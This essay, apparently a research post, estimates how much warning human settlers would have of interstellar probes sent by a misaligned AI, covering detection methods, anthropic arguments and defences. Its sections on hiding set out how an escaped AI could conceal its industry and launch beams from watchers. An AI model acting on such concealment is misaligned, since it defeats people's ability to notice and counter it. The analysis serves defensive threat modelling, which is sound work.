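Probes flying directly at 0.1c arrive at least a century after the light from their launch if the target is more than 11 light years away. The minimum distance for a century of warning rises to 100 light years at 0.5c and 9,900 at 0.99c. At shorter distances, that much warning requires the probes to pause for building along the way, or the AI's industry to be visible before the launch. Two 50-year pauses are enough at any probe speed, but probes from an AI as close as Proxima Centauri could arrive without stopping.

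## What could be seen coming, and what could be hidden

These warning times assume that somebody notices the launch as soon as its light arrives. Observers could look for heat from the AI's industry, light leaking from its launch beams, light from the probes in flight, and exhaust from their braking engines.

### Waste heat

A Dyson swarm absorbs starlight, uses the energy and gives it off as heat. According to Ellery, this glow peaks at wavelengths of about 10 to 20 micrometres. Sunlike stars emit little at those wavelengths, so even a small swarm stands out. A swarm that captured a thousandth of the star's light and re-emitted it at a few hundred kelvin would make the star look about 30% brighter at 10 micrometres.

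The largest recent search, Project Hephaistos, compared the visible and infrared brightness of about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. It found seven candidates, all red dwarfs, with 7 to 17% of their apparent light in the infrared. An earlier search by the project looked for partial Dyson swarms out to about 16,000 light years, but at that range it could set useful limits only on how common nearly complete ones are.

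Dust around young stars or from collisions between planets is the most common natural imitation of a Dyson sphere. Distant galaxies can also imitate one, because WISE, the infrared telescope used for the survey, blurs together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the sharper James Webb Space Telescope at two of the seven candidates and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. In one case, the star supplied 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to explain all seven. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a new case that could also be dust or a hidden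 background source.

The glow lasts as long as the swarm does, and a swarm under construction would brighten, unlike a background galaxy. But the glow would become visible only late in construction. In the simplified version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collectors double about every eight and a half months. They would capture a thousandth of the Sun's light only seven years before the swarm was complete, and a tenth little more than two years before. Watching for heat would therefore add about seven years of warning, rather than the full 31 years of the project.

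### Launch beams

Some of the light or microwaves aimed at a sail miss it and continue into space. Guillochon and Loeb (2015), in *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*, modelled a microwave beam that sends one-tonne craft from Earth to Mars. About a tenth of the beam leaks past the sail. At 100 parsecs, existing radio telescopes could detect the leak as a burst lasting tens of seconds. The beam sweeps across the sky because the sail starts in orbit around a planet, so it may cross distant observers. Guillochon and Loeb estimate that continuous monitoring would have about a 1% chance of catching the leak from such a system each time its origin and destination planets line up as seen from Earth.

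Guillochon and Loeb (2026), in *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails with the Roman, Rubin and Euclid*, repeated the exercise for a 1.5-terawatt laser. About 80 gigawatts would miss the sail, and a typical observer in the beam's path would see a single flash lasting about 30 seconds. The Roman space telescope, which launched in August 2026, could detect such a flash from anywhere in the Milky Way. Flaring stars and detector faults can look much the same, and a second flash is unlikely because each later launch has less than a one in 100,000 chance of hitting the same observer. About one detection in five would show two peaks 87 seconds apart, on either side of the sail's shadow, which would be much harder to mistake for a flare or a fault.

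Both papers are about traffic between planets. But a beam that launches an interstellar probe hardly moves across the sky, so observers outside it have almost no chance of seeing it. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* gives the 100-terawatt beam for a 0.5c starship a width of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ radians. By the paper's formula, the source would look as bright as 8 billion Suns to anyone inside the beam. At 100 light years, though, the beam would be about 19,000 km across, and 20,000 such beams would cover less than a billionth of a billionth of the sky.

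Even people at the destination would probably not see the launch beam. The launcher aims at where the target star will be when the probe arrives, but the light gets there earlier, so the beam misses the star by the distance the star moves sideways between the two arrivals. For a star 100 light years away that drifts sideways at 20 km per second, the beam misses by about 420 times the distance from Earth to the Sun if the probe travels at 0.5c, and by about 4 times the Earth-Sun distance if it travels at 0.99c. Imperfect optics scatter some light more widely, but that light is much fainter.

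Searches for launch beams have barely started. Radio astronomers listened for two weeks to KIC 8462852, a star about 1,470 light years away whose light has dipped erratically by as much as 20%, and detected nothing between 1 and 10 gigahertz. *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation* concludes that, at those frequencies, they would have detected beams for interplanetary craft, and beams for starships if Earth lay in their path. But all the representative beams in the paper use 68 gigahertz or more, so the search rules out very little. An AI that used beams to move cargo around its own system might still reveal itself before it launched anything to another star.

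### Light from the probe itself

Space is full of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. A fast craft reflects it forwards at a higher frequency, like a ball bouncing off a moving bat. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, calculated what a distant observer would receive. For a flat reflector seen from straight ahead, the apparent temperature of the radiation rises from 2.7 kelvin by a factor of

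(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c),

which is 199 at 0.99c. As the craft flies past an observer off to one side, the signal cools quickly while growing brighter. They know of no natural source of terahertz to infrared radiation that behaves this way. At 0.64c the effect is much weaker.

The paper doesn't support the claim that "at least we'll see them coming", which *Popular Science* made in a report headlined *Alien Spaceships Traveling At Near Light Speeds Will Still Be Visible*. Yurtsever and Wilkinson had not yet worked out how far away the signal could be detected, and the cooling that makes it distinctive depends on a changing angle of view. A probe coming straight at the observer would keep the same apparent temperature until it arrived.

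Reflected starlight shifts in the same way, as Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012) point out in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*. Visible sunlight reflected off a probe approaching at 0.5c would return as ultraviolet, whatever engine launched the probe.

Between the stars, a probe glows more brightly from its own heat than from the microwave background it reflects. Interstellar gas heats its front surface, and the probe's motion makes that surface look even hotter from ahead. The table assumes that a front surface of one square centimetre absorbs the gas's energy and radiates all of it forwards. It also assumes that a telescope is pointed at the right spot and can see objects as faint as magnitude 24.5, which is about the limit of the Rubin Observatory in a single visit.

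| Probe speed | Apparent temperature, reflected background | Apparent temperature, heated front | Range of detection | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 2.8 K | 18 K | negligible | none |
| 0.1c | 3.3 K | 110 K | about 20,000 km | under 1 second |
| 0.5c | 8.2 K | 650 K | about 900,000 km | 3 seconds |
| 0.99c | 540 K | 25,000 K | about 140 million km | 5 seconds |

At 0.5c the probe would look like a very cool brown dwarf, and at 0.99c like a faint, hot white dwarf. The distance at which it could be seen grows in proportion to its width. A craft 100 metres across would be visible about 9,000 times farther away, but would still give only about 7 hours of warning at 0.5c and 12 hours at 0.99c.

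Radar could help a little in detecting an approaching probe. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) simulated radar echoes from a metal model 8.4 cm long and found them far stronger when the craft was approaching than when it was receding. But a radar pulse has to reach the probe and return, so the echo from a probe travelling at 0.99c would arrive only slightly before the probe itself.

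### Braking exhaust

Armstrong and Sandberg expect a braking probe to emit characteristic radiation, but think observers would be lucky to notice it in the short time it lasted. They don't say how far away it could be detected. We can set a rough upper limit on that distance by assuming that all the fuel's energy turns into light with the Sun's spectrum, although most of it would go into the motion of the exhaust.

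A light fusion probe braking steadily from 0.1c over a year would burn 69 grams of fuel and release about 700 kilowatts. The same telescope could see the probe from about 0.8 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, which it would reach six days before it stopped. A probe with the same kind of engine braking from 0.5c would come into view about eleven days before it stopped. A 500-tonne replicator braking from 0.1c would release about 12 terawatts and be visible from the start of its burn, 0.05 light years out, giving about eleven months of warning.

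The exhaust might resemble a jet from a black hole or neutron star, since both contain hot gas moving at a sizeable fraction of c. A magnetic sail would be harder to spot because it has no exhaust. The 570-tonne craft described earlier would shed an average of about 160 gigawatts over the 52 years it spent braking from 0.1c, but that energy would be spread through very thin gas.

Detecting a light probe itself gives days of warning at best. Warning of years or centuries has to come from detecting the industry that launched the probe or the systems it has already settled.

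### Reasons to hide

An AI might try to conceal that industry. In *Hidden universal expansion*, Stuart Armstrong argues that it would do so because people who escaped might use billions of years in flight to develop technology to fight their pursuers. The expander would wait to build its Dyson swarms until it had surrounded them.

Commenters on the post replied that speed matters more than stealth. They argued that a civilization that wants distant resources should set out to get them whether or not it has seen a rival, so a rival's hiding wouldn't change what it does. Another commenter expected a race for empty systems at the edge of an expansion, with hiding more useful far behind it. These replies are convincing if several expanders are competing, but weaker if the AI's only possible opponents are nearby human settlers, who might not prepare at all unless they saw some sign of it.

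Armstrong and Sandberg think taking the cosmos discreetly would be "only slightly harder than blatantly doing so". They argue that people are unlikely to notice one Dyson sphere in a distant galaxy, and that once inside the Milky Way, the probes could use one such sphere or a few small solar collectors in perhaps a dozen systems. The probes could then travel to the remaining stars at lower speeds, which would make their braking fainter.

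Ivliev goes further and expects machines to expand quietly even if nobody is trying to hide. Under his quiet-expansion hypothesis, probes would be small, hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely, use local resources sparingly and make a limited number of copies. Surveys that look for enormous energy use could then find nothing even if probes were common.

Some of Ivliev's reasons for staying quiet would apply to a misaligned AI, since light probes and long hibernation save resources, but others would not. His civilizations limit replication because they consider it dangerous, and avoid disturbing living worlds because they want to preserve life. An AI with other goals might also consider replication dangerous but not care about preserving life. If it wanted as much energy as possible, it would eventually have to stop being quiet.

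### Choosing between speed and silence

Hiding mainly limits how much energy an AI can collect. For example, an AI might want to send two probes to each of the nearest 10,000 stars, with each probe carrying a 500-tonne replicator with a fission rocket for braking. If settlers 100 light years away were watching its star, it could capture no more than a thousandth of the starlight without being noticed.

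| Plan | Share of starlight captured | Time to launch the fleet | Flight to the settlers | Warning from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and visible, 0.5c | All of it | 1 month | 200 years | 107 years |
| Fast and hidden, 0.5c | One thousandth | 82 years | 200 years | None |
| Slow and hidden, 0.1c | 3 hundred-millionths | 1 year | 1,000 years | None |

The hidden plan at 0.5c can start about seven years before the full swarm would be finished, but it ends about 75 years later. If a rival were heading for the same stars, the AI could lose many of them because of that delay. If the settlers were its only concern, it could send the probes bound for them first and lose almost nothing. The slow plan needs very little industry, but the AI would have to stay unnoticed for 900 years after the light from its launch reached the settlers, while their telescopes improved.

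A 30-gram replicator removes most of the conflict between launching quickly and staying hidden, because launching the whole fleet at 0.5c in under two years takes only about four billionths of the star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg's "slightly harder" is therefore fair for their light replicator, but too optimistic for a heavy one launched quickly.

The launch beam would be fairly easy to hide as well. Guillochon and Loeb find that most of the detectable leak comes from small timing errors between the parts of the laser array. Their standard case allows errors of a tenth of a wavelength. If the errors were reduced to a ninetieth of a wavelength, which laboratories have achieved, less than a thousandth of the beam would scatter this way, and Roman could no longer detect the flash from the centre of the galaxy. If the AI could build a long enough coilgun, it could launch without a beam.

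Staying hidden is hardest once the AI has settled many systems. Each new factory must stay small, and its builders must judge correctly who is watching and how good their telescopes are. Any system that grew a large swarm early would reveal the expansion to everyone farther out, unless the front was moving almost as fast as light.

### Traces in the solar system

Probes that had already arrived could leave evidence much closer to Earth. Ellery thinks the Moon would make a good manufacturing base and suggests looking there for the remains of nuclear reactors. Fission produces neodymium-144 and barium-137, so reactor waste could change the ratio of thorium-232 to either of them in nearby material. These isotopes are stable or decay very slowly, so the trace could outlast the reactor by billions of years. Natural reactors once ran in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon, but they depended on groundwater,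 which the Moon lacks.

Asteroid mining would be harder to recognise because, Ellery concludes, it would be difficult to distinguish from natural processes. He also speculates that a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, such as a universal constructor, in exchange for the resources it took. A misaligned AI would be unlikely to do this. Ivliev lists other places where small, inactive machines could survive for a long time, including stable orbits and the groups of asteroids that share Jupiter's path around the Sun.

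A find like this would come too late to warn of the first arrival, but it might come before the probe had built much. If a 30-gram replicator doubled its mass every year, it would take 15 years to reach one tonne and 35 to reach a million tonnes. For most of that time it would be a small object on one of more than a million asteroids, and anyone who found it would have only one factory to deal with.

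## Checking the estimate against the empty sky

Nobody has ever seen the expansion front of a civilization or AI system spreading from galaxy to galaxy. If such expanders were common and slow, some should be visible by now, so the empty sky might be evidence that expansion is fast. But people can look for a front only if none has already reached them, and this selection effect changes what they can infer from an empty sky.

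### Two cones

A diagram with time running upwards and space running across shows the effect. An observer on Earth today is at the top, and two cones open downwards from that point, one inside the other. The wide cone contains every past event whose light has had time to reach Earth. The narrow cone contains every event from which a front moving at speed v would have had time to arrive. An expansion that began inside the narrow cone would already be here, while one that began between the two cones would be visible but would not have arrived yet.

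The fraction of the wide cone outside the narrow one is 1 − (v/c)³, the same as for the warning window. It is 0.999 at 0.1c, 0.88 at 0.5c, 0.27 at 0.9c and 0.03 at 0.99c. If fronts move at nearly c, a front has already overrun most of the places from which people could see one.

The chance of an empty sky also depends on how much of the universe the fronts have filled. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gives one formula for the filled share and another for the number of visible expanders. Together they imply that if a share g of the universe is still untouched, an observer in the untouched part sees no front with probability

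g^((c/v)³ − 1).

This assumes that expanders start at random places, that all fronts move at the same speed, and that observers notice every front whose light has arrived.

| Front speed | Chance of an empty sky, one millionth filled | 1% filled | Half filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 37% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.1c | 99.9% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.5c | almost 100% | 93% | 0.8% |
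| 0.9c | almost 100% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 0.99c | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% |

An empty sky is strong evidence against expansion at 0.5c if expanders have filled half the universe, but almost none if they have filled 1%. If they have filled a millionth, an empty sky is compatible even with expansion at 0.1c. To infer expansion speed from the empty sky, we need a separate estimate of how common expanders are.

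### An estimate from humanity's early arrival

Hanson and colleagues get that estimate from the date humanity appeared. Their model has three parameters: the rate at which expanders appear, how steeply that rate rises over time, and the speed at which they all expand. In the model, expanders visibly change the regions they hold and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

The steepness comes from the idea that intelligent life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ. The same law is used for human cancer, which typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell. On average, the steps divide a planet's habitable period into equal parts. Earth has about 5.4 billion years for complex life to arise. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or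 13 steps, but about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests only four. Hanson and colleagues use a power of 6 as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

With a power that high, most civilizations should appear long after today, on planets around small stars, which can last up to two thousand times as long as the Sun. Humanity then looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanders will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises on its own must do so before then. If humanity appeared at a typical time for such civilizations, expanders already hold 40 to 50% of the universe.

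In a universe that full, slow fronts would be easy to see, because the regions behind them would usually look much wider than the full Moon. For each speed, Hanson and colleagues compare how many newly arisen expanders see no others with how many see at least one. They find speeds below about a third of c "greatly disfavored". An empty sky becomes more likely than not only above about 0.75c. The formula above gives a roughly consistent result, a 39 to 50% chance of an empty sky at 0.75c when fronts have filled 40 to 50% of the universe.

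This conclusion is much stronger than the empty sky alone could support, and it depends on the hard steps, which Kipping notes other researchers have forcefully challenged. Without a steep power law, humanity may not be early, and neither a deadline nor a half-full universe is needed to explain its timing.

### How many expanders should be visible

In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2018) assumes that expanders appear in proportion to the number of Earthlike planets that formed 4.5 to 6 billion years earlier, rather than modeling hard steps. He sets the overall rate using the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were a random sample of all comparable observers who ever exist. Humanity's arrival time should then be fairly typical among civilizations that arise in untouched galaxies. The more common expanders are, the sooner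 they use up those galaxies, and the later humanity's arrival is relative to that of other such civilizations.

Olson calculated the rates for humanity arriving at the average time, one standard deviation late, and two standard deviations late. The table shows how many expanders people could expect to see in each case with perfect telescopes. The numbers are upper limits because they include expansions that would have started in space that another expander already held.

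| Front speed | Average arrival | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 35 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 0.3c | 1.2 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.5c | 0.24 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.7c | 0.066 | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| 0.9c | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The columns correspond to a universe that is about 3%, 37% and 82% full. In each column, the numbers are proportional to (c/v)³ − 1. Extending them to 0.99c gives 0.001, 0.014 and 0.05, so a visible front would be unlikely at that speed even if humanity had arrived very late.

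If humanity arrived at the average time and fronts moved at 0.5c, there would be a 79% chance of an empty sky. Under Olson's method, an empty sky is therefore strong evidence against 0.1c but hardly any evidence against 0.5c. Hanson and colleagues, by contrast, expect that at 0.5c most new expanders would already see another one. Olson also tried models in which gamma-ray bursts held back life in the early universe. In the most extreme of these, which he calls unrealistic, the number of visible expanders at 0.1c rose from 35 to 110, but the pattern across speeds stayed the same.

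### The self-indication assumption

Olson and Ord reach nearly the opposite result by using a different rule for reasoning about one's own existence, the self-indication assumption. It weights each hypothesis by how many observers with exactly our evidence the hypothesis predicts. If one theory predicts a thousand times as many civilizations that find themselves in an empty region 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang as another, it gets a thousand times the weight.

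Slow fronts leave more room for such civilizations. Suppose civilizations like ours appear at a rate γ, and a fraction q of them go on to expand. The untouched share of the universe is then exp(−γqv³s), where v is in units of c and s is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. The number of civilizations with our evidence is proportional to γ times that share. Olson and Ord know almost nothing about γ in advance, so they give every order of magnitude equal weight, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. The two factors of γ cancel, and adding up the exponential over all rates leaves

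1/(qv³s).

The assumption therefore multiplies the prior probability of each speed by 1/v³. Someone who initially gave 0.1c and 0.9c equal chances would multiply the first by 1,000 and the second by 1.37, and end up 99.9% sure of 0.1c.

Looking at the sky weakens this conclusion. The self-indication assumption favours slow fronts together with many expanders, and many of those should be visible. Olson finds that the chance of seeing none is v³, which is 0.1% at 0.1c and 73% at 0.9c. A survey that would have noticed every visible expander, but found none, therefore cancels the factor of 1/v³ exactly. If the survey would have noticed only a fraction f of them, each speed keeps the weight

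1/(v³ + f(1 − v³)).

| Share of visible expanders the survey would notice | Belief in 0.1c | Belief in 0.9c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 96% | 4% |
| 10% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Under the self-indication assumption, an empty sky never makes a high speed more likely than it seemed at the outset. Even a perfect survey only brings the probability of a high speed back to its original value.

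### Where the arguments part

The same two-speed prior gives a very different answer under self-sampling. In Olson's average-arrival case, observers should expect to see 35 expanders if the expansion speed is 0.1c and almost none if it is 0.9c. Observers with perfect telescopes who saw an empty sky would therefore be practically certain of 0.9c. But if their telescopes could detect only one expander in a hundred, they would still give 0.1c a 41% chance. The estimate depends about as much on how well astronomers could detect an expansion as on the choice of anthropic rule.

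Neither rule has won general acceptance. The best-known objection to self-indication is the story of the presumptuous philosopher, who keeps betting that the universe holds many observers even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Olson calls the assumption the weakest link in his 2020 argument. Self-sampling has its own problems, because the answer depends on which observers count as comparable and on how habitable planets around small stars will be in the distant future. It also oddly implies that a harsher early universe can raise the number of expanders people should expect to see today.

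Olson and Ord proposed a test of self-indication. If the rule is right, the highest practical speed should turn out to be surprisingly low, so Breakthrough Starshot should run into "frustrating, unforeseen difficulties" on the way to 0.2c. Starshot is now on hold, but a lack of funding explains that at least as well as technical trouble does.

The arguments also differ on whether expanders would be visible. Hanson and colleagues concede that expanders might change their regions too subtly for astronomers to have noticed. Their model could still hold in that case, but an empty sky would no longer constrain the speed of expansion. They suggest searching the sky for faint circular borders instead. Ivliev makes a similar point about machines that expand quietly.

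Perhaps no expanders exist, and then the empty sky gives no information about their speed. Very few would be needed to fill the universe. Kipping calculates that if expanders could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and one galaxy in a million had ever produced one, fronts moving at 0.1c would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. By Olson's formulas, hundreds of fronts would also be in view from Earth in the 0.1c case, so that case fits the evidence only if fronts are very hard to see.

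Kipping adds that self-indication favours a universe about 63% full, where civilizations are common but still have room to appear. He takes this as tacit support for the existence of expanders, though he accepts that something else could be keeping civilizations rare or silent. Self-indication is a strong assumption, because it counts as evidence for expanders even though nobody has found any.

### What galaxy surveys exclude

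Olson and Ord left open what share of visible expanders astronomers would already have noticed. Most searches have looked for waste heat from whole galaxies, rather than from single stars as Project Hephaistos did.

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and other extended sources recorded by the WISE telescope and found no such civilization. They selected candidates by infrared colour, but dusty or star-forming galaxies can have the same colours as galaxies full of swarms. The search therefore excludes only expanders that use more than about 50 to 80% of a galaxy's starlight.

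In 2016, Brian Lacki searched for a more extreme case, whole galaxies behind a screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background. He found none among roughly three million galaxies. The search could have detected a galaxy like the Milky Way behind such a screen out to about 2.3 billion light years, but it would have missed any galaxy whose screen was incomplete or warmer.

Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, studied about 20,000 galaxies and concluded that waste heat could be at most 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that these percentages do not describe any individual galaxy. Huang and colleagues divided a typical amount of infrared light by the brightness of a galaxy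 like the Milky Way. They also excluded galaxies that looked like starbursts or active black holes, which may have removed the galaxies that most resemble a settled one.

Curtis and colleagues instead modelled each of 129 nearby galaxies separately, using up to 24 wavelength bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. They fitted the light from stars, dust and any active black hole, then checked whether adding Dyson swarms improved the fit. To measure the method's sensitivity, they added simulated heat from swarms to the real data. The method detected swarms in half of the elliptical galaxies when the swarms absorbed 4 to 5% of the starlight. In spirals, which contain more warm dust, the swarms had to absorb about 20% to reach the same rate.

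None of the real galaxies needed swarms to explain its light. Dusty black holes looked the most like swarms. In the model, for example, swarms that took 18% of the starlight could explain the infrared light from the galaxy M77, but this fell to 10% when Curtis and colleagues left out the galaxy's centre, where the black hole is.

The search covered so few galaxies that expanders could still be common. If a search finds nothing in N galaxies where it would have detected an expander, then at 95% confidence, at most about 3/N of galaxies have one. Curtis and colleagues put the limit at 2.6% of galaxies for room-temperature swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight, and at 14.6% for swarms that capture 5%.

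These limits are far too weak to test the models. Kipping's half-full universe differs in that half of all galaxies would be in settled regions, but those galaxies would be behind fronts that have not yet reached Earth. Astronomers see nearby galaxies almost as they are today, so if no front is close to Earth, every galaxy in a local survey will look untouched. Only deeper surveys can find more distant settled galaxies. In Olson's average-arrival case at 0.1c, a perfect survey out to a billion light years would find, on average, just one of the 35 visible expanders. That corresponds to the 3% row in the table above, which leaves someone who accepts self-indication 96% sure of 0.1c.

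The surveys are better at ruling out the most crowded scenarios. If humanity arrived two standard deviations late and expansion fronts move at 0.1c, the nearest visible one should be within about 90 million light years. Olson thinks the 2015 search has probably ruled this out.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) estimates that one distant expander would cover 0.1 to 1% of the sky, a patch at least ten times as wide as the Moon. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about ten million galaxies. They would have fewer wavelength bands for most of these, and in their tests with fewer bands, the method reliably recognised swarms only if they captured at least 15% of the starlight. Astronomers would learn more from finding one expansion than from any number of empty surveys, because they could work out its speed from its shape.

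### An AI built on Earth

A misaligned AI that spread between galaxies would look like any other expander. Olson notes that even if most alien species had no wish to expand, a few accidents with badly designed superintelligence could be among the largest visible phenomena in the universe. Astronomers have not seen such an accident, but this doesn't show that AI systems rarely escape control, because the sky would look just as empty if civilizations able to build them were rare. Surveys constrain only how often expanders appear. Olson and Ord find that an empty survey doesn't change the estimate of q, the fraction of civilizations that go on to expand.

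Self-indication lowers q, which makes humanity's prospects look worse. But q counts any expansion that starts from a civilization like ours as a success, even one by an AI that killed its makers and then settled other galaxies. A lower q therefore means that disasters after which nothing expands are more likely, and an expanding AI is less likely.

The evidence on speed concerns fronts that cross millions of light years after technology has matured. If Hanson and colleagues are right that such fronts move at more than half the speed of light, an AI from Earth might eventually do the same, but its first probes could fly at 0.1c and pause for decades at every stop. We could infer more about those first probes from a low limit on the fronts' speed, since an early AI could hardly outdo every mature civilization. But that limit would apply to flights between galaxies, and a probe that only has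 to survive the trip to Proxima Centauri might go faster.

The emptiness of the Milky Way doesn't help us choose between the four probe speeds either. Even at 0.01c, a front would cross the galaxy in a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age, so an old expansion at any of the four speeds would have reached the Sun long ago.

Galaxy surveys would also miss the early stage of an expansion, which matters most to human settlers. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to the Milky Way, using their method to study the Sun's neighbourhood. The astronomer could confidently detect an industry here only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years, long after an AI from Earth would have passed Proxima Centauri.

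## What defenders could do with the time

Suppose an AI has just launched probes from its home system, but people there still control a launcher of their own. They could send faster craft after the probes. A probe with speed v₁ and a head start of T years is v₁T away when a pursuer leaves at speed v₂. The gap closes at v₂ − v₁, so the pursuer catches the probe at a distance of

v₁v₂T ÷ (v₂ − v₁).

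A 0.6c pursuer sent ten years after a 0.5c probe catches it 50 years later, 30 light years from home. If the probe's target is closer than that, the pursuer arrives too late. The last two columns of the table give the longest delay that still lets the pursuer reach the target first.

| Probe | Pursuer | Catch-up distance after ten years' delay | Longest delay, target at Proxima | Longest delay, target at 100 light years |
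|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.1c | 0.11 light years | 380 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.1c | 0.5c | 1.25 light years | 34 years | 800 years |
| 0.5c | 0.6c | 30 light years | 17 months | 33 years |
| 0.5c | 0.99c | 10 light years | 4.2 years | 99 years |
| 0.99c | 0.999c | 1,100 light years | 14 days | 11 months |

Faster craft can easily overtake slow probes, but *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) notes that the growth in spacecraft speeds has to level off near the speed of light (c). In the 2025 forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone expects later craft to catch any settlers who leave in the next couple of decades. An AI that launched early at 0.1c would run the same risk, but it would be almost impossible to catch if it waited until it could launch at 0.99c.

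The pursuer would also have to destroy the probe, which it could do by releasing a cloud of dust. A 0.6c craft passes a 0.5c probe at a relative speed of 0.14c, at which a grain of about a microgram carries the 800 kJ that Armstrong and Sandberg treat as fatal. If the pursuer knew the probe's position to within 100 metres, less than a kilogram of dust would give a 95% chance of hitting a frontal area of one square centimetre. If it knew the position only to within 1,000 km, it would need about 80,000 tonnes. The probe would be hard to locate because it is small and dark, and its heated front faces away from anyone behind it. An AI with a high fan-out might also have launched 20,000 of them. Pursuit could stop a few slow probes, but probably not a fast fleet.

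An alarm signal is cheaper than a pursuer and travels faster, but it helps only if somebody at the target can act on it.

### Getting there first

Defenders could also settle the targets before the AI does. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss this as a way for a dominant group to stop dissidents from escaping. Because the universe is expanding, dissidents who leave fast enough can get permanently out of reach. The group's best option is to fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes" in advance. These could sit unobtrusively in each system and do nothing except prevent unauthorized changes.

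Even a short lead would help defenders. If both sides' factories double once a year, a police probe that lands ten years before a hostile replicator will have about 1,000 times as much industry when the replicator arrives. Sandberg finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources pre-empts the other completely. He also finds that a group does better by settling nearby systems slowly at first, then using their resources to go farther at high speed. Both results would favour an AI just as much if it had the larger industry.

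Police probes would be self-replicating machines under AI control, so a mistake in their goals could cause the disaster they were built to prevent. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, JordanStone (2026) considers a similar "enforcer" with enough resources to overpower any single system. He worries that it could become corrupt or drift from its original values, and that its surveillance would conflict with free will. Armstrong and Sandberg say that one side's reasonable defence looks like aggression to the other, which gives everyone a reason to go first.

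Defenders who refuse to expand into space also take a risk. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes friendly AI systems that work for governments or companies with no interest in space. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could then use unclaimed resources to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet or to steer a large asteroid into Earth. The post concludes that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from the rest. A commenter replied that a huge, thin laser structure would be fragile and that a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck it. That possibility is a good reason to act early, but a projectile would not help against an AI that had already built up its industry far from Earth.

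A civilization elsewhere could also claim some territory before the front reached it. Olson calculates how much, assuming it starts expanding as soon as it sees a rival's launch, both sides move at the same speed, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. For a rival 3 billion light years away, his formula gives the latecomer 97% of the volume it could have settled alone if both expand at 0.1c, 35% at 0.5c, and 0.6% at 0.99c. In absolute terms, the latecomer's volume is largest at about 0.75c. Two such rivals in opposite directions would enclose the latecomer if the common speed exceeded about 0.29c. If they were 90 degrees apart in the sky, the speed would have to exceed 0.76c.

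These boundaries would last only if whoever arrived first could defend its territory.

### A war between galaxies

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy belongs to a civilization that can use all of the galaxy's energy and has nothing important left to invent. He concludes that the war would be defence-dominant, meaning that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking.

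The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. Millidge estimates that a whole galaxy's lasers could concentrate about 10³⁵ watts on a spot with a radius of a few hundred kilometres. By his figures, that would vaporise Earth in about a thousandth of a second, though he writes ten microseconds. The target would get no warning, because no light from the attack could arrive before the beam. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could predict roughly where stars and planets will be by then, but not the position of anything that changes course at random.

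A habitat that changed its velocity by just 1 metre per second after the attacker last saw it would drift about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance in 5 million years. An attacker using a beam with a radius of 300 km would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ shots to cover everywhere the habitat could be. At 1,000 shots per second, the top of the range Millidge suggests, that would take 9 million years. The same search would take five days from 100 light years away and 13 minutes from Proxima Centauri. Millidge therefore expects defence to have only a small advantage between neighbouring stars.

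The attacker could instead send relativistic projectiles, which destroy their targets by hitting them at a large fraction of c. A projectile can look for its target on the way and steer towards it, but the light from its launch arrives first. Millidge says a 0.9c projectile from Andromeda would give at most 250,000 years of warning, and Rob Wiblin repeats the figure in a popular video about the essay. The correct figure is about 280,000 years, because the projectile still has 250,000 light years to cover at 0.9c when the light from its launch arrives.

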